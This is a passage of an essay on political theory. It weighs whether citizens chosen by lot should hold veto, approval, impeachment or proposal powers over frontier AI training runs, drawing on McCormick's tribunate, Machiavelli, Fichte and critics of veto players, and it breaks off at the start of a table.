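The most damaging objection to this case is that people with a veto can use it to force others to act, as Licinius and Sextius did in Rome. A citizens' panel with no power to give orders could still tell a developer that it will object unless the company pays for a hospital, or withdraws a product that has nothing to do with the run.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a run is worth $500 million more to the developer than it costs, and that each month of delay loses the developer $20 million. If the panel can stop the run for good, the developer is better off paying the panel any amount under $500 million than losing the run. If the panel can only delay the run by a month, the developer would pay at most $20 million to avoid the delay. The panel's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose from a veto, and having no other power does not reduce it.

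Montesquieu admitted that when each power in the state can reject what the others do, the natural result is "repose or inaction", but he thought that events would force them to move, and to move together. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit argues against the modern form of the complaint, that too many veto points lead to gridlock and inefficiency. Both are thinking of powers within one state, which all suffer if the state has no budget or cannot defend itself. But a developer needs its training run and the panel does not, so nearly all the pressure to settle falls on the developer.

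A defender of the veto can reply that a blocker can do only limited harm to a developer. A blocker cannot leave the developer worse off than if the run had never happened, because the developer can always refuse the demand and drop the run. Somebody with the power to give orders has no such limit and could have the chips train a model of his own. The limit rules out the worst abuses, but it may be very high, because a company that has borrowed billions of dollars to build data centres cannot leave them idle for long. The defender can fairly add that requiring approval is no better in this respect, since citizens can sell their approval as easily as a promise not to veto.

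Fichte offers a better reply, perhaps without meaning to. He expected the ephors to approach the officials before suspending the government and, if possible, get them to correct the fault. That is bargaining by threat of veto, and he saw nothing wrong with it. The ephors would be asking the government to correct the same fault that would justify the suspension, and they would lose their lives or liberty if they suspended it without cause.

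A law on compute keys could copy this. The panel could object only on grounds published in advance, such as a missing safety test, and would have to withdraw its objection once the developer had dealt with the problem. Demanding something else in return for withdrawing an objection, such as a new hospital, would be an offence. The penalty would have to be far milder than Fichte's, since most people chosen by lot would never object if doing so risked a treason trial. A court might cancel objections made on unpublished grounds and dismiss members who had tried to trade.

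Limiting objections to grounds listed in law would reduce the bargaining but not end it. A panel that objects because a test is missing is in effect telling the developer to run the test. Forbidding the citizens to give reasons would avoid this, but it would leave the developer guessing and give the citizens the kind of unexplained power that Pettit's editors are meant to challenge. In practice, a power only to block is also a power to insist on the terms the law lists, and whoever writes the list holds much of that power.

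## The people's tribunate: citizens chosen by lot who can veto and impeach

A panel that can only object relies on others to write the rules and punish violations. John McCormick's people's tribunate would rely on them less, because its members could also call referendums and bring charges against officials. He based the design on the Roman tribunes and a much later plan for Florence, whose officers had a milder way to block decisions.

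### Passing the decision up

The Medici family lost control of Florence in 1494. When they returned in 1512, they abolished the Great Council, the large assembly that had voted on laws and taxes while they were away. Niccolò Machiavelli tried to persuade them to restore it, in a plan of government he wrote for Pope Leo X, a Medici. The introduction to Machiavelli's *Discursus florentinarum rerum et autres textes politiques* (2015 edition) dates the plan to between November 1520 and January 1521.

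In the plan, nine Lords ran the city from day to day. They came from a group of sixty-five citizens who served for life. Thirty-two of the sixty-five governed each year alongside a single head. Below them were a council of two hundred, who also served for life, and the Great Council of a thousand members, or at least six hundred. Leo would choose the sixty-five and the two hundred himself, and Machiavelli reminded him that he could choose his friends.

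Sixteen officers called gonfaloniers, who represented the city's districts, would watch the friends. Four of them at a time would serve for a month as provosts. One provost would live in the palace with the nine Lords, who could do nothing in his absence. He would take no part in their decisions, but he could stop one and refer it to all thirty-two. Two provosts would sit with the thirty-two and could refer a matter to the two hundred. Any three of the sixteen gonfaloniers could then take it to the Great Council.

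So a provost could only send a decision to a larger body, not block it for good. A veto that delays an action or refers it to another body is called a suspensive veto. Machiavelli thought it a mistake to let one body stop an action unless somebody else could then take the matter up. The same power also worked against deadlock. If the Lords quarrelled and decided nothing, a provost could take the question from them and give it to people who might answer it, which no Roman tribune could do by vetoing.

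By inference, a provost for compute would be a citizen who sits in on a regulator's meetings about a training run and has no vote, but can refer the decision to a larger panel. If she was wrong to worry, the developer would lose only the time the panel took.

The provosts are a weaker precedent for choosing citizens by lot than they may seem. *12.02.17, McCormick, Machiavellian Democracy*, a review of McCormick's book, says Machiavelli recommended a lottery. But Machiavelli let the pope decide whether to appoint the sixteen gonfaloniers himself or have the council appoint them. He mentions drawing lots only to decide which four served as provosts each month and which of those four lived with the Lords each week. While Pope Leo was alive, the provosts could not act without his permission.

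### Fifty-one citizens for a year

*Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic* (McCormick, 2010) argues that elections favor the rich because money buys a candidate a bigger reputation, a more distinctive appearance and better public speaking. Rich people can also fund poorer candidates or bribe them. McCormick concludes that ordinary citizens need some offices that the rich may not hold.

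McCormick sketched an American tribunate in *Contain the Wealthy and Patrol the Magistrates* (2006). Other theorists argue about the later version in his book *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), where he sets out to revive three old practices: closing some offices to the wealthiest citizens, combining lotteries with elections, and letting the whole citizenry judge political trials.

Each year a lottery would pick fifty-one American adults. It would leave out the wealthiest tenth of households and give extra weight to African Americans and Native Americans, according to Equality by Lot's *Machiavellian Democracy*, a critical blog post about the book. It would also leave out people who had made a career of public office, as the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule notes in *Power to the People*, his review. Members would serve once, for a year. They would meet every working day and receive a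 year's salary, according to Arlen and Rossi (2020), in *Must Realists Be Pessimists About Democracy?*

In that year, by majority vote, the tribunes could:

- veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision;
- call one national referendum, whose result would have the force of a federal statute if the voters approved it;
- start impeachment proceedings against one federal official in each of the three branches.

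After a veto, Congress would have to wait a year before proposing the same law again. The tribunes could also vote by two-thirds to enlarge their own powers or to exclude more of the wealthy, but only if voters approved the change in a national referendum. At the end of the year, two-thirds of the next fifty-one tribunes could indict them, individually or together, much as Fichte's ephors had to answer to their successors.

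The majority rule would require twenty-six of the fifty-one members to stop a bill, whereas in Rome one tribune could do it. The review that mentions Machiavelli's lottery describes each member as having a personal set of vetoes, which would come to 153 a year instead of three. But Arlen and Rossi describe a majority vote, as does the Equality by Lot post, and it is hard to see how McCormick could call the powers limited if each member had three vetoes a year.

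### Beating a rationed veto

Vermeule found an obvious flaw in limiting the tribunes to one statute veto a year. People who want a bad law can have Congress pass two, and the tribunes can't veto both. He thinks it "cannot be right" to let the tribunate use each power only once.

Users of the trick would still need a majority in Congress twice, and the tribunes would choose which of the two laws to strike down. McCormick's scheme also contains a partial remedy, though this is an inference from his list of powers. The tribunes could veto one law and ask the voters to repeal the other by referendum. Users of the trick would then need either a third law or confidence that the voters would keep the second.

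The ration does harm even if nobody is scheming. If tribunes use their veto in February, they can't block a worse law in October, but if they save it, they may never use it. But Arlen and Rossi stress that citizens should use such a drastic power sparingly, and a ration is a crude way to ensure this.

Arlen and Rossi would split the tribunate into five assemblies of fifty-one citizens. One watches office-holders and may start one impeachment a year. The other four watch lobbying, outside campaign spending, ownership of the media and private philanthropy, and each gets one veto and one referendum a year in its own field. In Arlen and Rossi's example, Congress wants to extend the tax deduction for charity to what most people would call political activism. The philanthropy assembly spends its term on the bill, calling witnesses and holding hearings, and then vetoes it. Meanwhile, a second assembly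 calls a referendum to undo *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision on campaign money, and a third impeaches a lawmaker suspected of taking bribes.

This gives citizens four vetoes a year instead of three, four referendums instead of one, and one impeachment instead of three. Its main benefit is that fifty-one amateurs no longer have to follow the whole federal government. It doesn't stop Vermeule's trick, because if Congress passed two bad laws on campaign spending, the campaign-spending assembly could veto only one. That assembly's single veto also has to cover the president and the Court, whereas McCormick's tribunes have one veto for each branch.

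They would also have members serve two years, to build up expertise. McCormick concedes that ordinary citizens take longer than the powerful to see where their interest lies, which makes his one-year term an odd choice.

### Keeping the rich out

The exclusion of the wealthiest tenth has drawn more criticism than the vetoes. Nadia Urbinati and Camila Vergara object that all citizens in a democracy should have the same political rights, and that closing an office to some of them violates this principle even if it benefits poorer people. Vergara's objection carries some weight because she belongs to the same school of thought as McCormick.

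Harting (2023), in *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, gives the fullest reply. He accepts that equal rights belong to a just society but denies that they should constrain people in an unjust one. He draws a parallel with the right to strike. Workers sometimes cannot win a strike without occupying the workplace, which infringes the owner's property rights. Anyone who thinks they may do so, because the alternative is continued oppression, should by the same logic accept that poorer citizens may have a political office reserved for them.

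The parallel is useful but limited, because a strike is temporary and a constitution is meant to last. Harting recognises that if the law permanently divides citizens into wealthy and non-wealthy, it may teach everyone that the division is natural. He would therefore make the tribunate temporary. Every ten years or so, a convention would report on whether it had reduced the political privileges of wealth, and voters would decide by referendum whether to keep, change or abolish it. He would also consider giving it more power while it lasted, such as special vetoes over tax policy.

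The case for a tribunate depends on the rich really controlling policy. Arlen and Rossi cite research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that ordinary Americans had almost no independent effect on policy once they had accounted for the preferences of economic elites and organised interest groups. Wouter Schakel found a similar bias towards the affluent in the Netherlands, where incomes are much more equal and private donations matter less in elections. But Arlen and Rossi say that their argument holds only if such findings do, and Vermeule points out that McCormick takes the dominance of the rich as given.

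Even on that diagnosis, the cutoff may be in the wrong place. The studies mostly concern the top tenth, because very rich people seldom answer surveys, but Arlen and Rossi worry at least as much about people with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The cutoff would exclude both a successful dentist and a billionaire from the draw, but the billionaire would hardly miss his place, since he can hire lobbyists. Harting concedes that the wealthy could still bribe the tribunes.

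A random draw of fifty-one people from the whole population would include about five from the wealthiest tenth, too few to outvote the others. The case for excluding them therefore rests on how five confident, well-educated people might influence the discussion. Graham Smith and David Owen, whom Harting quotes, want to know what the public would think "without the adverse influence of the wealthy". They would extend the exclusion to other kinds of public participation, including small deliberating panels and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. An organiser could use such panels to test the idea, running some with members of the wealthiest tenth and some without on the same question, and comparing their answers. Harting notes that hardly anyone has tried class-specific bodies with real authority.

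Prinz and Westphal (2023), in *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, would drop the exclusion and draw members from everybody living in the country. They think that tests of income or education commit a tribunate in advance to one conflict, between rich and poor, when new conflicts between ordinary people and elites may not follow that line. Their tribunate would also go well beyond blocking, by putting neglected issues on the political agenda and experimenting with policy. The review of McCormick's book raises a related doubt about whether his tribunes would agree on anything, since non-wealthy Americans include both Tea Party supporters and progressives. That objection applies at least as strongly to a wider draw.

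For compute, Prinz and Westphal seem to have the stronger argument, though this is an inference. The people with most to gain from a training run are the developer's staff, investors and suppliers. A wealth test would exclude many of them but miss others, such as a junior employee with unsold shares, and it would also exclude wealthy people with no connection to AI, such as many dentists. A rule against serious financial interests in the developer or its rivals would target the problem more directly, and courts already apply this sort of rule to jurors. It would need a sensible threshold, because anyone with an ordinary pension may own a little of several technology companies.

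### Amateurs and their advisers

Equality by Lot supports choosing citizens by lot but argues that McCormick's body would fail, partly because fifty-one people are too few to represent a country accurately. A calculation supports this. If 40 per cent of Americans opposed a measure, a fair draw of fifty-one would produce a majority against it about 7 per cent of the time, before anyone had heard any evidence. With five hundred members, this would almost never happen. Equality by Lot adds that lobbyists could easily find and reward members of such a small group. They would have more trouble with several hundred people voting in secret, because they couldn't check whether a bribe had worked.

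McCormick answers doubts about competence by pointing to experiments in which ordinary citizens reached well-informed judgements after hearing evidence and discussing it. The post replies that the organisers of those experiments supplied evidence from both sides, whereas tribunes would have to decide whom to call. Amateurs rarely know which experts to invite, and members of a citizens' assembly in British Columbia relied on their staff for this.

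Vermeule also worries that the experts may share the outlook of the people the tribunes are supposed to check. McCormick would make the experts as non-partisan as possible, but Vermeule is right that this misses the point, because elites in both parties can share the same bias. An AI expert could be neutral between Democrats and Republicans and still assume that the next training run should happen. Many of the people who understand frontier training best have worked for a developer or hope to. A better rule for compute would let the developer choose some of the witnesses and known critics of the run choose others, and have the witnesses question each other in front of the panel.

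He also says that McCormick overlooks existing lay bodies. The Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, for example, must include members of the general public. Such bodies only advise, so they offer little evidence of how citizens would handle a veto, but an AI regulator could use them as a starting point.

### Leaving the last word to the voters

The undated, unsigned abstract *Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* describes neo-tribunes who would have no veto and could only call referendums to repeal laws. If three of their referendums failed, a new group would replace them all. The wealthy could serve, since the scheme's supporters think McCormick's exclusion of them conflicts with individual freedom. The supporters also think lawmaking would be faster than under a veto.

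Under the three-failures rule, neo-tribunes lose their jobs if the public keeps disagreeing with them. McCormick's tribunes have little to lose by using a veto badly, short of an indictment, because they cannot be re-elected. The neo-tribunes would presumably choose popular causes, which is fine if the aim is to represent the majority but works less well if it is to protect people the majority has forgotten.

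Arlen and Rossi give a reason to be wary of any referendum. They cite Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who argue that most people vote according to the groups they belong to and pick up their policy views afterwards. Arlen and Rossi think Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union was a poor way to settle policy questions about membership, because much else influenced voters. They keep the referendum anyway, hoping that a tribunate of non-wealthy citizens would make voters think about their economic interests. That may be optimistic, since nothing would stop the parties from campaigning as usual.

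People also disagree about whether citizens chosen by lot should be able to call a referendum at all. A post on Equality by Lot argues that they should not. A lottery makes the group typical of the country but not each member, so a tribune who suggests a referendum speaks only for herself. The post concludes that such a body should only vote on proposals that come from elsewhere. A commenter replies that somebody always has to speak first, and that the call has the whole group's authority once the majority has endorsed it. This reply seems sufficient for a referendum on an existing law, but less convincing when one persuasive member could write a new law and get a tired majority to back it.

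A repealing referendum could strike down a rule that allowed certain kinds of AI training, but it would be almost useless against a single training run. The run would probably finish before the campaign did, and a vote could not undo the training afterward.

### One veto a year over training runs

McCormick was not writing about AI, and applying his design to training runs takes several further steps. First, his tribunes veto acts of government, and so do Arlen and Rossi's, even in fields such as philanthropy where the people under scrutiny are private citizens. A company's decision to start a training run is private, and no official in the United States licenses runs, so tribunes would have no public act to veto. If Congress created a licence, tribunes could veto it, which would stay fairly close to McCormick's design. A key in the chips would let them block the company directly, which is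 a new kind of power.

If the tribunes get one such veto a year and five developers each plan two frontier runs, the tribunes can stop one run in ten. Vermeule's trick is much easier here, because submitting a second training run takes some paperwork, while passing a second bad law takes a majority in Congress. A developer could submit a frightening plan it never meant to carry out, wait for the veto, and then submit the run it wanted. It could also split one large run into stages and apply for each. Even an honest developer would benefit if the tribunes used their veto on a rival in January, because they could not veto its own runs for the rest of the year.

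The ration would also distort the tribunes' own judgement. Suppose each run could be scored for danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the tribunes saw the ten runs one at a time and wanted to veto as dangerous a run as they could. Their best strategy can be worked out backwards from December. A veto saved for the last run would stop a run scoring 50 on average, so the tribunes should veto the second-last run only if it scores above 50. A veto saved for the last two runs would stop a run scoring 62.5 on average, so they should veto the run before those only if it scores above 62.5. By the same reasoning, they should let the first run, in January, go ahead unless it scores above 85. A run that scored 80 would therefore go ahead in January but would be vetoed in December if the tribunes still had their veto. If the developers doubled the number of runs to twenty, the threshold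 for the first would rise to about 92.

Real tribunes would have no such scores, but they would face the same temptation to let a bad run through in case a worse one followed. That is a serious fault in a power meant to stop disasters.

To deal with splitting, the law could count all the computation that goes into one model as a single run. It could also give the tribunes one veto for each developer, so that using a veto on one would not protect its rivals. Or it could return the veto if a court confirmed the tribunes' grounds, for example that the developer had skipped a required test, just as a tennis player who correctly challenges a line call keeps the challenge. This would work only for grounds that a court can check, which rules out forecasts about a run that never happened.

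The simplest change is to drop the ration and let the tribunes veto only on published grounds, as with a block-only key. McCormick needs a ration because his tribunes may veto a law for any reason.

McCormick's one-year wait would also hurt a developer more than it would hurt Congress. Most laws are just as useful a year later, but at the rate frontier runs are growing, a run that the tribunes vetoed this year and allowed next year would be about a quarter of the size of the newest ones. Legally, the veto would only delay the run, but the developer may well abandon it. The developer would also have a strong reason to change some of the training data and call the result a different run, so somebody would have to define "the same run" before the first veto.

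### Whom citizens could accuse

A veto can block only the training runs that developers submit. It can't stop a company that trains a model in secret or an official who takes a bribe to ignore violations. This is the best argument for letting lay keyholders accuse people as well as block runs, and it makes the impeachment power McCormick proposes more relevant to compute than his referendum.

Under the US Constitution, the House of Representatives impeaches federal officials and the Senate tries them. Conviction removes the official, and the Senate may also bar them from future office. McCormick would let the tribunes start this process. Applied to compute, they could accuse the head of a licensing agency or a government official who held a key. They could not impeach the chief executive of an AI company, who holds no public office. But McCormick's broader theory, in the 2010 article, would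 have citizens judge private individuals as well as officials for political crimes. A law on compute could similarly let the tribunes ask a court to bar an executive from running any company that trains frontier models.

The offences would need to be things a person knowingly did: hiding a run, giving the keyholders false information, bribing or threatening one of them, or starting the chips despite an objection. An honest mistake about what a model could do should not count, though it would have counted for Fichte's ephors.

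They would also need to cover corrupt refusals. If citizens can accuse an official for approving a run but never for blocking one, the official can stay safe by refusing every run. The tribunes' power to accuse would then work as a second veto, with no limit on its use.

The tribunes who bring a charge should not also judge it. McCormick favours a verdict by the whole citizenry, and Arlen and Rossi find encouragement in the popular courts of ancient Athens. But a national vote on whether an executive lied about a safety test would have all the faults of a referendum, and much of the evidence would be secret. Machiavelli's plan for Florence offers a better model, a court of thirty citizens, drawn from the councils, to hear appeals in serious criminal cases. He thought that a few citizens would not dare to punish powerful men, but that thirty would, because nobody could tell how each had voted.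 A fresh jury of about that size, drawn separately from the tribunes and voting in secret, could see confidential documents and would be independent of the accusers.

McCormick's limit of one impeachment a year in each branch would matter less than the limit on vetoes. If two officials in the same agency were corrupt, the tribunes could impeach only one of them that year, but ordinary prosecutors could still charge the other with bribery. A harder problem is that a case against a large company could easily last longer than the tribunes' single year, and their successors would have to learn it from the beginning or drop it. Arlen and Rossi's two-year terms would help. So would a permanent staff, though the staff would then know far more about each case than the citizens they worked for.

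## The case for letting citizens approve and propose

McCormick's tribunes can veto, impeach and call a referendum, but they would spend most of their year reacting to other people's decisions. A lay keyholder who can only object to training runs would have even less say, because the developer picks the run and somebody else sets the grounds on which the keyholder may stop it.

Writers who think citizens need more than a veto want two different things. Some political theorists want ordinary people to help write the laws. Many critics of the AI industry want the public to agree before anyone builds the most powerful systems. A key that approves training runs would not meet the first demand, because it gives its holder no way to propose anything.

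### Capture from outside and from inside

Austrup (2024) argues in *Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation* that a small wealthy elite captures democracies in two ways. External capture works from outside the legislature, through corruption (legal or illegal), privately owned media and philanthropy. Lobbying backed by campaign donations would be a legal example. Internal capture works through the legislature's membership, where the affluent hold far more than their share of the seats. Workers make up most of the labour force in most countries, but people who had working-class jobs when they entered politics rarely hold more than 5 per cent of the seats in a national legislature.

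Suppose most members of a parliament own a second home, and none of them ever introduces a tax on second homes. Nobody has lobbied or bribed them. A tribunate could veto an unfair tax bill, but in this case there is no bill to veto.

Austrup proposes a different remedy for each kind of capture. Citizens need what he calls editorial power to counter pressure from outside, which lets them advise on decisions, contest them and oversee the people who make them. They need authorial power, a share in making the law, to counter an unrepresentative legislature. He thinks reformers must supply both, and complains that theorists who use the Roman tribunate as a model have concentrated on editorial power.

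The complaint is fair about the emphasis but somewhat understates the tribunes' powers. McCormick's tribunes could call a referendum whose result became a federal statute, which is lawmaking, and Prinz and Westphal want their tribunes to set the agenda as well as contest it. But neither scheme changes who sits in the legislature, where Austrup locates internal capture.

### Reserved seats and party lists

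Austrup's remedies for internal capture are a "plebeian quarter" and working-class party-list quotas. The political theorist Lawrence Hamilton had already proposed a scheme that fits the name "plebeian quarter". Harting reports that Hamilton would give the least powerful groups or classes the exclusive right to elect at least a quarter of the national parliament, and fill the rest through ordinary party elections. A quarter of a 400-member parliament would be 100 members. If they voted together, they would need only 101 of the other 300 to carry a bill.

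Party-list quotas would instead make parties put working-class people on their candidate lists. In many countries each party publishes a ranked list, and a party that wins eight seats sends its top eight names to parliament. The quota's effect would therefore depend on the ranking, and parties already tend to sort their candidates by class. A party with twenty candidates could meet a quota of a quarter by putting five workers at the bottom, win eight seats and send no workers. An effective quota would have to cover the top of the list too, for example by giving workers one of each successive four places.

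Many countries have used similar measures for women. *Electoral quotas and group representation* (2020) distinguishes reserved seats from party quotas and legislative quotas. Early reserved-seat policies in countries such as India, Pakistan and Taiwan set aside less than a tenth of seats, while some recent ones guarantee between a third and a half. A quarter would fall within the range of these precedents.

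Hamilton's scheme controls who votes, whereas a list quota controls whom they can vote for. Unless the law also restricted the candidates, warehouse workers voting for the reserved quarter might elect a barrister. With a quota, a party leader might pick workers who never defy her. Harting expects non-wealthy representatives to pursue the interests of non-wealthy people more often than rich representatives would, partly because they share their disadvantages, but he grants that this won't always hold.

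The worry that ordinary people lack the knowledge to draft rules largely does not apply to either remedy, because members of a parliament work full time, for years, with staff to help them.

Austrup's argument can be extended to compute, though he was not writing about AI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system to stop training runs above a set size. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit, because any fixed limit goes out of date as better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute. That panel would decide which runs the keyholders saw. If it set the limit too high, citizens with keys could not stop the runs below it. By Austrup's reasoning, ordinary citizens should sit on the panel, whether or not they also hold a key.

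### Assemblies that can start a law

Camila Vergara, who objects to McCormick's exclusion of the rich, would give ordinary people a much larger role in lawmaking. In her dissertation, *Assembling the Plebeian Republic* (Vergara Gonzalez, 2019), she argues that representative governments decay even when everybody obeys the law, because the wealthy gradually gain power. Citizens vote in elections and referendums only as individuals, and better-organised groups have already used both for their own ends. She wants an institution in which ordinary people meet and decide together. The only surviving example she finds in modern constitutions is the cantonal assembly, used in two Swiss cantons.

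Her "plebeian branch" of government would have two parts. A network of local assemblies, as inclusive as possible, could start legislation, veto it and periodically revise the constitution. A separate office would enforce the assemblies' decisions and, on their behalf, monitor and impeach public officials. The division makes sense because hundreds of local meetings could hardly run an investigation.

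She draws on the philosopher Condorcet, who drafted a constitution for the French republic in 1793. Under it, an elected assembly would have governed, and citizens in primary assemblies would have checked its laws and abuses. She says her own branch also aims to judge those who rule, not to achieve self-government. That aim is a little hard to reconcile with a power to start legislation. Perhaps the best reading is that the assemblies would legislate where their rulers had refused to.

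Dulęba (2026), in *Realistic Normative Democratic Theory*, thinks the project needs refining but treats it as a real alternative to existing liberal democracy. He also cites research that finds most citizens uninterested in politics and poorly informed. This is a particular problem for open meetings, because only people who are free and choose to come will attend, and a company with a data centre nearby could fill the hall with its employees. A lottery can at least invite people who would never volunteer.

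For compute, again by inference, the assemblies would be better suited to setting general rules than to deciding on single training runs. One assembly could propose that every frontier run must have an outside security audit, and the others could discuss it over several months. But briefing hundreds of meetings on one company's confidential plans would be impractical. The enforcement office may be the more useful half of the design, because it would give somebody a duty to act when a developer ignored a refusal. In Vergara Gonzalez's proposal, though, the office impeaches public officials, so a legislature would have to extend its powers to cover companies.

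Austrup's seats and Vergara's power to start legislation both support letting citizens propose. Neither is a reason to require a citizen's signature before a particular run, a demand that comes from the AI debate.

### Asking the public first

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of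 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The demand for buy-in in effect gives the whole public the power to approve. The prohibition stays in place if nobody asks the public or if the public is indifferent.

The signatories gave different reasons. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say in decisions that will shape everyone's future. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, objects that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. His description fits the scientific condition much better than the public one, because the public might not want a system even if it passed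 every safety test. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be beyond our control. If so, the scientific condition can never be met, and there is no need to ask the public.

The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the 64 per cent as agreement with the statement. But as Hardin words the finding, it covers only the half about scientific agreement, so it doesn't show how many people want a public veto or a public vote. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, subtracted the 5 per cent from 100 and said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.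 That goes too far, because people can dislike the status quo for many reasons, and some of the 95 per cent may have had no opinion.

A critic could fairly complain that "strong public buy-in" has no stated threshold or method of measurement, and that it's unclear which public counts. Aguirre speaks of humanity, but the poll covered one country. The standard is also hard to apply to a training run, because the developer may not know beforehand whether the run will produce superintelligence. A law would probably have to go by the size of the run instead.

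A panel chosen by lot could at least give a numerical measure of public support. Suppose a run needed the approval of thirty-four members of a panel of fifty-one, or two-thirds, and the panel voted before hearing any evidence. If 55 per cent of the public favoured the run, a random panel would produce a simple majority for it about three times in four, but would reach thirty-four votes only about 6 per cent of the time. If 75 per cent favoured it, the panel would reach thirty-four about 93 per cent of the time. A two-thirds rule would therefore distinguish strong support from thin support fairly well.

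### Conditions and threats

Most consent comes with terms. A landlord may allow one dog but not three, and citizens with the power to approve training runs could set terms too. Suppose a developer asks to train a model for a hundred days. The citizens might approve fifty, require an outside laboratory to test the model at that point, and have their consent expire after sixty days unless they renew it.

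Citizens with only a veto could seek the same terms by threatening to object, but their leverage ends when their time to object runs out. If the developer promises a test on day fifty and then skips it, the citizens have nothing left to veto. Under conditional approval, the developer would have no permission to continue past day fifty without the test.

Some conditions could be built into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues list tamper-proof caps on the number of operations and offline licensing, under which a chip needs a valid licence to work. They admit that many of the hardware mechanisms are not ready. Hardware is well suited to enforcing a size limit because chips can count operations. It is not well suited to enforcing a required test, so the laboratory would have to report to the panel, which would then sign for the next stage.

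The signing scheme would complicate this, because every keyholder has to sign the same file. If the citizens will accept fifty days and the regulator wants eighty, the chips stay idle until the two agree on one plan. If the keyholders disagree only about the maximum, the strictest one in effect sets it.

Review dates matter because a size limit weakens over time. If better methods halved the compute needed to train a given model every year, then in two years a limit set today would allow a model that would now take four times that much compute to train.

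A defender of the block-only key could reply that the law might give citizens another chance to object at day fifty. That would recover much of the advantage, provided citizens noticed that the developer had skipped the test.

Conditional approval also gives citizens more power than a plain approval key, which only lets them sign the developer's plan or decline to. To change the plan's size, a citizen needs a legal right to write terms, which Montesquieu would have called resolving. That right needs limits, or she could demand a hospital in return for her signature, as a blocker might. Even then, she can only set terms for a run that a developer has submitted. She can't call for a run to search for new antibiotics or propose a rule for every company.

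### Sharing the blame

A citizen who approves a run shares responsibility for what the model does, including if it later helps somebody spread a disease. A citizen who could have objected but kept quiet may feel less guilty, though she is also at fault if she saw the danger. The difference in feeling still matters, because the prospect of guilt over an approval could put decent people off serving.

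The developer might also try to avoid liability by citing her signature in court as proof that the people had agreed. A statute could prevent this by providing that a panel's approval leaves the developer's liability unchanged, just as a driving licence doesn't excuse a driver who runs somebody over. It could also protect members from lawsuits over honest mistakes, while still punishing those who took bribes.

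It is harder to see how fifty-one people could consent for everybody else. A patient who agrees to a risky operation bears the risk personally, but most of the people a dangerous model could hurt would never have sat on the panel. Reiter's *The Authorship Principle* defines democracy as the shared capacity of people who live under laws to take part in making them, and argues that even elected representatives separate citizens from that power. By this standard a panel chosen by lot would fall short too, and it would leave out people in other countries. A panel is better understood as giving permission in the public's name, as a planning committee does. This is weaker than consent, and supporters of an approval key would do better to claim only that the panel gives permission.

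### A stamp for the developer

Hammond warns in *Democratic Innovations after the Post-Democratic Turn* that citizen engagement that elites engineer and citizens do not control can help keep existing structures in place. An approval panel could easily have this effect. The company would choose the run, an agency would choose the briefing papers, the citizens would sign, and the company would advertise a model that the public had approved. With a veto, the company would have less to advertise, since it could say only that nobody had objected in time.

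Hammond's complaint is about control, so the reply has to be that citizens should have more of it. They would need to be able to call their own witnesses and refuse without penalty. A power to propose would also help, because citizens who help write the tests that every run must pass do more than answer a company's question. This is the best reason to combine the power to propose with the power to approve. It works better for approval than for a veto, because a panel that approves a run endorses the result.

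Approval may also become a habit, as critics say it has for American grand juries, which seldom turn a prosecutor down. A new panel for each run would have no habits yet, though its permanent staff might. The power to attach conditions gives a worried panel an option between reckless approval and outright refusal, but a panel that can always ask for one more test may never refuse. Counting refusals would not show whether panels approve out of habit, since developers might have withdrawn their worst plans before any panel saw them.

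### When the experts disagree

The Statement on Superintelligence answers the objection that citizens cannot judge safety. Scientists have to agree on safety, and the public decides whether it wants the technology, so citizens do not have to settle disputes between scientists. However, a sizeable group of dissenting scientists can keep the prohibition on superintelligence in place forever, even if the public wants it lifted. Many signatories would accept this because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. If the same rule applied to every frontier run, it would probably stop most of them.

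With either an approval key or a veto, the panel would therefore have to decide on an ordinary frontier run while the experts were still arguing.

A panel can avoid settling some of these arguments by attaching conditions to its approval. Say one expert predicts that a model will be able to break into hospital computers after a quarter of its training, and another thinks it never will. The panel can approve the first quarter, have an outside laboratory test the model on a sealed network, and read the results before approving more. But this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues use a limit on compute, rather than tests of dangerous capabilities, as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests can miss unforeseen failures. A cautious panel could choose a lower limit, but it would have to guess how low is low enough.

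## The case against giving citizens a veto at all

A power to object and a power to approve would both let citizens stop a training run from starting. A sceptic can agree that AI is dangerous and still think it a mistake to give citizens this power. She can argue that each extra veto makes change harder, that people suffer while a useful run waits, that developers abroad would carry on regardless, and that expert inspectors would check a run better than citizens could.

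### How extra vetoes shrink the choices

The standard version of the argument about change comes from *Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. In the simplest version of the theory, each veto player has an ideal policy and accepts any change that brings the law closer to it. Tsebelis uses the term "winset" for the set of changes that can pass.

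Suppose the law requires forty days of outside testing before a frontier run, and somebody proposes a different number. A regulator whose ideal is ten days would accept anything below forty. An auditor whose ideal is twenty-five would not go below ten, because anything shorter is further from twenty-five than forty is. A citizens' panel whose ideal is thirty-five would not go below thirty.

| Veto player added | Ideal | Would accept | Changes that can still pass |
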